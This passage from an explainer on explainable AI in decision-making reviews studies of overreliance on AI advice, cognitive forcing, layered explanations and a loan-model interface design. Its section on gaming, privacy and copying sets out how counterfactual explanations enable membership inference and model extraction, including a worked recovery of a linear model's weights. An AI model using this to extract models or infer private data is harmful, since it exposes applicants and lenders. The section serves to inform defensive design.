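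Research papers usually call these relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). A low holding-firm rate is a sign of overreliance. Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who always follows the AI has a switching rate of 1 and a holding-firm rate of 0, and someone who always ignores it has rates of 0 and 1. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement gets about 0.5 for both. In all three cases the rates add up to 1. The sum exceeds 1 only if people are more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong, which is what a good explanation should achieve.

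If the advice and the explanation appear together, it's unclear which one changed a user's mind. Researchers can compare a group that sees explanations with one that doesn't, or show the advice and the explanation at different points in the same decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that used the second method, where the advice was a prediction.

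### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

He and colleagues used the two-stage test in their loan experiment. Their 306 participants each judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. In a pilot study, people without AI advice were right about 60 percent of the time. The researchers chose the ten cases so that the AI judged seven of them correctly.

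Everyone saw the AI's advice before the second decision, but the explanations offered varied across five groups. The first group got no explanation. The second had a dashboard with five tools: partial dependence curves, a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation, a what-if simulation and the steps of a decision tree. The third used a scripted chatbot that offered the same tools through buttons and menus. The fourth group's scripted chatbot also steered people towards the three features they had named as most important in their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot powered by GPT-4, which called the same tools.

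| Explanations | Final accuracy | Switching rate | Holding-firm rate | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model chatbot | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the AI, whose accuracy was 0.70. All four kinds of explanation significantly lowered the holding-firm rate, and the language-model chatbot lowered it significantly more than the dashboard did. Only the scripted chatbot without steering significantly raised the switching rate. People took longer partly because the researchers required them to open at least two explanations in each chatbot conversation.

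Suppose a bank officer and the AI disagree about 100 applicants, and the AI is right about 60 of them. At the mean rates of the group without explanations, the officer would correctly switch to the AI's answer in 21 cases and correctly keep their own in about 23, for a total of 44 correct decisions. At the rates for the language-model chatbot, the figures would be 29 and 4, for a total of 33. The officer would get 40 right by ignoring the AI and 60 by always following it.

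This calculation probably exaggerates the harm. In the experiment, people's final accuracy on disagreements was 46 percent without explanations and 42 percent with the language-model chatbot, a difference that was not significant. The published rates don't translate directly into a share of all decisions because they are averages over people, some of whom had very few disagreements of a given kind.

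In every group, the two rates add up to less than 1, as if people were more likely to resist good advice than bad. This may have more to do with the choice of cases than with the participants. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, and the researchers deliberately included two that the model had made with high confidence. Those applicants may have misled people too. The results for the language-model group also call for some caution, because the researchers added it after registering their hypotheses and planning the other four groups, so its participants were not part of the original random assignment.

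The paper's abstract reports that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the hypothesis tests don't support this. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. The researchers also compared the features people named as most important with SHAP's ranking for the same case, and the language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. SimXAI had helped people answer questions about a model while they could consult it, which is a different skill from judging when to follow the model.

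He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do. In their exploratory analysis, participants who found the explanations more useful tended to hold firm less often (a correlation of −0.30), as did those who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the features (−0.29). These correlations fit the theory but can't establish it, since people inclined to agree with an AI may also rate its explanations highly.

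Another possible reason appears in the chat logs. Some people asked the language-model chatbot for its own opinion, for example "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" An answer that matched the prediction could easily sound like independent confirmation, even though the chatbot got its information from the same loan model.

Other experiments that measured these rates also found that explanations made people more willing to switch, but their results for holding firm differed. *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises one by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations affected the switching rate but had no significant effect on the holding-firm rate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to more correct switching than explanations based only on features. They also lowered the holding-firm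 rate compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points.

### Why the AI's accuracy matters

Whether it pays to make people more willing to follow advice depends on how often the advice is right. If q is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and there are only two possible answers, then:

share of correct final decisions = q × switching rate + (1 − q) × holding-firm rate

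The table applies this to 100 disagreements, using the mean rates from He and colleagues' experiment. It assumes that people behave the same way when the AI's accuracy changes.

| AI right in | No explanations | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 disagreements | 37 correct | 56 correct |
| 60 of 100 disagreements | 44 correct | 45 correct |
| 40 of 100 disagreements | 48 correct | 38 correct |

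A study with a very accurate AI could therefore report a large benefit from the chatbot even if people had only become more likely to follow the AI, because following it every time would have got them 90 right.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations improved people's performance, but the AI working alone would have done better still in each one. In one study, people detected fake reviews with 51 percent accuracy alone and 75 percent with help, while the AI scored 87 percent.

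Their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some groups saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave reasons for an answer to the logic question.

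People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone in all three tasks, which used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions, but explanations did not significantly increase the benefit. For beer reviews, accuracy was 82 percent for people alone, 84 percent for the AI, 89 percent for people who saw its recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent for those who also saw the words that supported its answer. Explanations of the recommended answer tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but not on the book reviews.

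The researchers also tried showing an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to agree with uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI still needs to work out the right answer. Replacing the software's highlights with an expert's didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so poor explanations were probably not the main obstacle.

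### What the reviews and meta-analyses found

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a 2023 review of 48 user studies, gives the most favourable summary of interactive explanations. The reviewers conclude that these explanations make AI advice seem more useful and improve the joint performance of people and AI, but take longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflict. The review divides interactive explanations into three classes according to the role interaction plays in explaining. The class names roughly suggest choosing what to see, changing something and holding a dialogue.

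The finding about time is consistent with He and colleagues' experiment. The finding about performance is harder to reconcile with that experiment, or with Liu and colleagues' study, where what-if controls did not make people's predictions more accurate than static explanations did. Joint performance would also improve if interaction simply made people follow a fairly accurate AI more often.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, mostly compare explanations with no explanations and don't isolate the effect of interactivity. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included nine articles. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people working alone, by 0.59 standard deviations. But they did only 0.07 standard deviations better than people who saw the advice without explanations, with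 a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.30. Almost all the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

The second comparison is based on only 11 results from 999 observations, and the results varied considerably. The estimated range for the true effect in a new study is −0.59 to 0.74. Explanations may therefore help noticeably in some settings and do harm in others, even though the average effect is close to zero.

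*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. That result is weaker evidence about explanations than a direct comparison, because experiments with and without them may differ in many other ways.

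The relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was always 73 percent accurate. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to overrule the AI's advice. A bank would therefore benefit from measuring how accurately its loan officers decide without an explanation page before designing one.

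More trust in an AI system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. But in He and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more switched to its advice more often both when it was correct and when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, and trust was not significantly related to accuracy in cases where people and the AI disagreed.

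In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models showed a similar pattern, appearing to make people rely more on the AI without making them more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable, which could be a problem in a busy bank or hospital.

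*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. In one of the comparisons, people corrected the AI's mistakes 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

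### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make it much easier to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will just accept the advice. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people.

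Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze that size unaided is slow, but following a coloured line through it is fairly quick. People given the route in words instead ("left, up, right, up") overrelied about as much as those given no explanation.

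In the clearest version, the line turned blue after going through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. People also overrelied less when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze, which suggests that some overreliance in poorly paid online studies comes from a reasonable decision not to make the effort.

Unlike a route through a maze, which proves that an exit is correct, an attribution chart for a loan doesn't prove that the applicant will repay. The loan officer can check that the bars add up to the score, but they will add up even if the model is wrong about this applicant. Explanations of real models also rarely highlight the models' mistakes.

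An explanation could make some parts of a loan decision easy to check. For example, if the page linked the debt ratio to a list of current debts, the officer could quickly spot a loan that the applicant had already repaid. A chart showing that debt lowered the score by 0.5 would show how the debt figure affected the score, but not that the figure was wrong.

People who look at the underlying evidence also seem to be more sceptical of the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. The relationships were weak, and people may look at the evidence because they already distrust the AI.

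### Making people think before they agree

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes someone think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions with 199 participants. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

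The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
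| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice still decided correctly far less often than people who hadn't seen it. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly either, so people must have lost most of this gain by doing worse when the advice was right. This trade may be worthwhile if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, for example if wrongly refusing treatment is worse than an unnecessary check-up.

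People found the forcing designs more complex. Across the designs, those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between these designs. The benefit of forcing also varied with how much people enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the whole task, including choosing a replacement, rose from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy such thinking. Among others, accuracy rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change.

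The group that decided first followed the same procedure as a two-stage test. Participants in the study by He and colleagues may therefore have had some protection against overreliance that users of most products lack, because those products show their advice immediately. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-price experiments, guessing first also removed the disadvantage of visible model weights. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from deciding first.

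### Whether experiments exaggerate overreliance

In many experiments, people make dozens of similar decisions in a row. Bansal and colleagues gave each person 50 reviews, and Buçinca and colleagues used 26 questions. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected that people stop paying attention during such a series. A doctor who consults an AI about one difficult patient a day might be more careful.

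In one study, 47 people guessed the professions of 50 people from short biographies, with advice from a real model. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the model was wrong about exactly one in each block, which let the researchers track overreliance over time. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others had to wait at least an hour between blocks. Half of each group saw highlighted words as explanations.

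Overreliance generally rose during the series, and people spent less time on each biography. In the single-session groups, the fitted trend rose from about 47 percent in the first block to 60 percent in the last. But splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help. People's average overreliance did not differ significantly between the two formats, and an analysis of the trend over time suggested that overreliance was higher with short sessions.

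Zhang and colleagues don't settle the question. Participants found the repeated sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have kept them fresh, and people may also come to trust an AI over time however the work is arranged. Fatigue can't easily explain the whole pattern in He and colleagues' loan experiment, because participants judged only ten applicants, although this took some of those using a chatbot about an hour.

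A stronger criticism is that most experiments give people no chance to find out when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included groups that received such feedback.

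When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that explanations give people something to learn from. For example, a loan officer who keeps learning that the model was wrong about people with short credit histories can start to question refusals where the explanation shows a long bar for credit history.

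None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. Good performance by a person and an AI together also doesn't prove that the explanation helped. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. With explanations, participants did better than the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

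Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer. Even a perfectly rational person would make mistakes under those conditions, so the results can't show that people are biased towards AI advice. For example, someone who never learns how often the AI is right has no sound basis for deciding how often to follow it.

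Real loan officers have a similar problem, because a default may come years after the decision and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could give officers faster feedback by having them practise on old applications from people who received loans and showing them the outcome after each decision. If it randomly chose which officers saw explanations and which received feedback, it could also test directly whether the two work better together.

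## Choosing and combining techniques

After collecting users' questions, for instance with the question bank, a team still has to decide which techniques to build. The table compares the five families of techniques. Two families have two rows each, because what-if simulation and counterfactual explanations differ in cost and risk, as do the two kinds of chatbot answer.

| Technique | Question it answers | Skill the user needs | User's time | Risk of an unfaithful answer | Control it gives | Computing cost |
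|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and attributions | Which inputs counted, and how much? | Reading signed bars against a baseline | Short | None for a simple formula, higher for estimates | None | From almost nothing to millions of model runs |
| What-if simulation | What if this input were different? | Little, but the user needs an idea to test | Several minutes | Low | Over the inputs | One model run per change |
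| Counterfactual explanation | What would change the output? | Little | Short | Low for the model, higher as real-world advice | Over which inputs may change | A search with many model runs |
| Chatbot that calls explanation software | Anything the software covers | Little | Long | Medium: wrong calls, misreported results | Over the topic | A language model plus the explanation itself |
| Language model's account of itself | Why did you answer that? | Little to read it, a lot to check it | Short | High | None, unless users can edit the reasoning | Some extra text |
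| Views of internal workings | What has the model inferred? | Little for a simple panel, expertise for a circuit graph | Short to very long | Medium to high: labels can be wrong | Steering, in some tools | Access to activations, and training beforehand |
| User correction | How can I fix this? | Knowledge of the subject | Long | That of the explanation it relies on | Over the model itself | From one edited weight to full retraining |

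These ratings are rough, and they depend as much on the model as on the technique.

Combining techniques lets users check one against another. If a chatbot tells the refused applicant that debt was the only problem, a what-if page can show that a debt ratio of 20 percent would still lead to a refusal. It therefore makes sense to pair a technique that is easy to use but may be unfaithful with one that runs the model directly.

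### How much to show at once

A complete explanation is of little use if users don't finish it. In interviews reported in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), an expert complained of "30 plots slapped down", and users often read only the first sentence of a long text. But *Incremental XAI* (2024) cites research in which oversimplified explanations reduced trust.

Explanations don't always add to people's mental load. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people who received explanations as rules rated the mental demand of a task at 59.4 out of 100, compared with 64.1 in a baseline phase without explanations. Practice may account for some of that drop.

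Progressive disclosure is a compromise in which the interface shows a short answer first and more detail on request. Designers of early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) proposed it for AI explanations after two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating.

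Before trying the program, the 74 participants in the first study expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After using both, they split evenly over which they would use again. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge alone thought it took the context of the writing into account. Both versions actually used the same model, which only added up the effects of individual words, so a short answer can make a model seem more sophisticated than it is.

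In the second study, some of the 12 students saw the coloured words only after clicking "How was this rating calculated?". One wanted to click again for "bullet points to tell me why it works". Springer and Whittaker suggested showing a sentence about the method on the first click, the most influential words on the second, and the remaining words and details of the training data on later clicks. They did not compare this design with showing everything at once.

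There is still little direct evidence for layered explanations. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a layered design that its developers have yet to evaluate, and Huang and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure for displays of model internals without testing it. Some indirect support comes from findings that irrelevant details weaken the effect of relevant ones and that visible weights can distract people from unusual cases.

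Progressive disclosure is still a sensible default, because it takes little effort and keeps the detail available. Its main weakness is that users who misunderstand the short answer have no reason to click for more. Anything that could change a decision, such as a warning that the training data included nobody like the applicant, should appear on the first screen.

### Sentences, numbers and guidance

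Fluent sentences are easy to read but can be hard to check. An applicant cannot verify an explanation such as "Your debts were a serious concern." If the explanation is instead "Your debt ratio of 40 percent lowered your score by 0.5 compared with the average applicant," the applicant can compare the ratio with their own records, and an auditor can recalculate the change in score.

An explanation can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose after the AI's answer and levelled off once the explanation appeared, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. Some of the explanations were heatmaps, so the effect may not be specific to language. In its explanations, a bank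 could let a language model write the connecting words while ordinary software inserts every number.

Designers also have to decide how much to guide users. Free controls let applicants ask questions the bank didn't expect, but some people don't know where to start, and others spend their time on features they already have opinions about. Prepared buttons such as "lower my debt" help people who don't know where to start, but they also let the bank choose the questions. A bank whose model used postcodes could offer buttons for debt and income but none for postcode. It is better to start with prepared buttons and keep the free controls one click away.

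There is little evidence on which kind of guidance works best. Kruschel and colleagues compared a chatbot with fixed written guidance, but their study was too small to establish which works better.

### Gaming, privacy and copying

The more an explanation reveals about a model, the more it can help people who want to cheat the model, copy it or learn about someone else.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the cost of gaming in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so they paid participants if a model classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw the model's weights and a calculator that showed how changes in their behaviour would affect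 their payment.

With this information, people gamed the standard models enough to worsen predictions by 23 percent on average. The researchers also trained models that accounted for how easily people could fake each behaviour, which reduced the loss to about 8 percent. Sending extra texts, for instance, is easier than getting other people to call. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income to begin with, so the figures may not carry over to a bank that checks payslips.

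Applicants game a lending model if they respond to an explanation by moving a debt into a relative's name, but not if they pay the debt off and this makes them more likely to repay the new loan. A bank can openly explain how it uses debt if it also verifies the figures.

Privacy attacks can target the people in the training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including one by Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose attack guessed whether a person's record was in the training data from the distance between that person's data and the counterfactual the system offered. In one test on credit data, it identified 5.13 percent of people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 percent of people outside it. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would have identified 1 percent. In several tests on other data, the attack did little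 better than chance.

An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it concerns. Suppose someone finds the refused applicant's attribution chart and knows the model's weights and the average applicant's values. The bar for income is −0.8, the weight is 0.8 and the average is 4, so the applicant's income must be 4 + (−0.8 / 0.8) = 3, or 3,000 euros a month. The same calculation gives a debt ratio of 40 percent and two years of credit history. Training methods that protect the people in the training data don't prevent this, because the applicant isn't one of them. The bank should therefore protect stored explanations as carefully as the applications themselves.

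Copying a model may take surprisingly few queries. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies of a model on its answers and counterfactual explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a copy of an income-prediction model made with 1,000 queries agreed with the original in about 93 percent of cases.

A linear model is even easier to copy. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole decision rule if the search uses a smooth distance measure, such as one based on squared differences. With that kind of distance, the nearest approved case for the refused applicant changes income by +0.768, the debt ratio by −4.8 and credit history by +1.728. The search scaled each feature by its median absolute deviation (1, 10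 and 3). Dividing each change by the square of that number gives:

0.768 / 1 = 0.768  −4.8 / 100 = −0.048  1.728 / 9 = 0.192

These are the model's weights of 0.8, −0.05 and 0.2, all multiplied by 0.96. Because the counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, it also reveals the constant on the same scale. Anyone who knows the deviations can then reproduce every decision. If the search adds up the differences instead, as in Wachter and colleagues' method, someone copying the model needs at most one more counterfactual than the model has features, so at most four for the loan model. Four well-chosen queries to a what-if page that displays unrounded probabilities would reveal the full formula.

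Limiting the number of queries therefore does little to protect a model this simple, and copiers can spread larger attacks over several accounts. Rounding the probabilities makes copying less exact. The bank also has to weigh secrecy against its legal duty to explain decisions, and a copy isn't always harmful. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that a copy could let people estimate their chances without formally applying, since an application can affect their credit score.

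### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values normally require a model run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, so 20 features require 1,048,576 runs and 30 require more than a billion. At one millisecond per run, that would take about 17 minutes for 20 features and 12 days for 30. Averaging over 100 background applicants, instead of using one average case, would multiply the number of runs by 100.

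Running many cases at once is much faster. In *Verified SHAP* (2026), the standard exact method took 9 seconds on a German credit dataset but produced no result for two others. A new method designed for neural networks solved those two in 25 and 133 seconds.

Approximations run the model on only a sample of the subsets. Their error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. With very large samples, running the model may no longer take most of the time. In tests of the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), fitting the final regression took almost all the time once the sample exceeded 10,000.

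The choice of approximation also affects how stable the estimates are. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares Kernel SHAP with a method that samples orderings of the features. In an example with ten features, the ordering method gave steadier estimates from the same number of samples, but each sample required 20 model runs, compared with 2 for Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP was the better choice when running the model accounted for most of the computation.

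Users may notice this instability when they reload a page. Suppose software estimates the refused applicant's bars for credit history (−0.6) and debt ratio (−0.5), each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The two bars would then appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A single run also doesn't show how far off its estimates might be. In *Verified SHAP*, repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to estimate this error took 123 to 351 seconds, which is too long for an interactive page. The bank could instead calculate the attributions once, when it makes the decision, and store them with their margin of error.

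### One loan model, three audiences

Many explanation interfaces are designed without user research. In the publications that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, only 28.3 percent of the projects involved people in analysing what users needed. The following design assumes that the bank has researched the needs of the refused applicant, the loan officer and the developer.

The applicant's main question is "What would have got me the loan?", so the page opens with a counterfactual explanation: "With a debt ratio of 16 percent instead of 40, the model would have approved this application." The three recorded values appear next to it, each with a button to report a mistake. The applicant can also click to see an alternative that combines a smaller cut in debt with a higher income, or to open a what-if page.

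The bank decides against an attribution chart for this page because income would have the longest bar even though debt may be easier to change. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which most participants responded sub-optimally to an explanation of how much each feature mattered.

To test the page, the bank could give people a fictional refusal in which the recorded debt ratio is 40 percent but the enclosed documents show 15 percent. The design has failed if they notice the mistake no more often than people who receive an ordinary letter, or if they can't predict that a debt ratio of 20 percent would still lead to a refusal.

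The loan officer needs to know whether this applicant's score is right. The officer records a decision before seeing the score and the three inputs, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Each input links to the documents behind it. The officer can also request the attribution chart. The interface has no free-form chatbot, because a similar one increased overreliance in He and colleagues' loan experiment.

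The bank also rejects what-if controls on the live application. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 applications at a European bank whose officers couldn't override the model but could change the inputs and run it again. The officers' bonuses depended on how much they lent, not on whether customers repaid. In one case, the model refused an applicant with liabilities of 23,000 euros. The officer lowered the figure to 10,000 and slightly raised the income, and the application passed. The officer then tried 19,000 euros, which failed, before going back to 10,000 and booking the loan.

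Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found that loan officers ran a bank's rating model 1.83 times per application on average. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of runs was associated with a 10 to 15 percent higher default rate. The paper estimated that the incentives to manipulate the model's inputs reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers could still experiment on a copy of the application if every change to the real one required a document.

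The bank needs to test the officer's page on past loans with known outcomes, including some with outdated debt records. The page has failed if officers who use it make no better decisions than officers who see only the score. After launch, the bank should watch for applications that pass just after someone edits them.

The developer wants to know whether the model treats the whole range of applicants sensibly. The bank chooses to show the developer the model's formula, or feature curves if it moves to a more complicated model, and attributions for all applicants. A preview shows which applicants' decisions would change after an edit. The bank rejects a summary written by a language model because it might reverse the direction of an effect and would save little time for someone who can read the numbers.

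To test this display, the bank could plant faults in a copy of the data, such as a duplicate income column. The display has failed if developers using it find no more faults than colleagues who have only the raw data and accuracy figures. The test is not easy to pass, since data scientists in a study by Kaur et al. missed more than half of the planted problems.

All three displays should draw on the same stored record of the model version, inputs, baseline and results. The officer's page should also include the applicant's letter. Otherwise, when an applicant phones the bank about a letter that mentions debt, an officer looking at the bars may say that the main problem was income.
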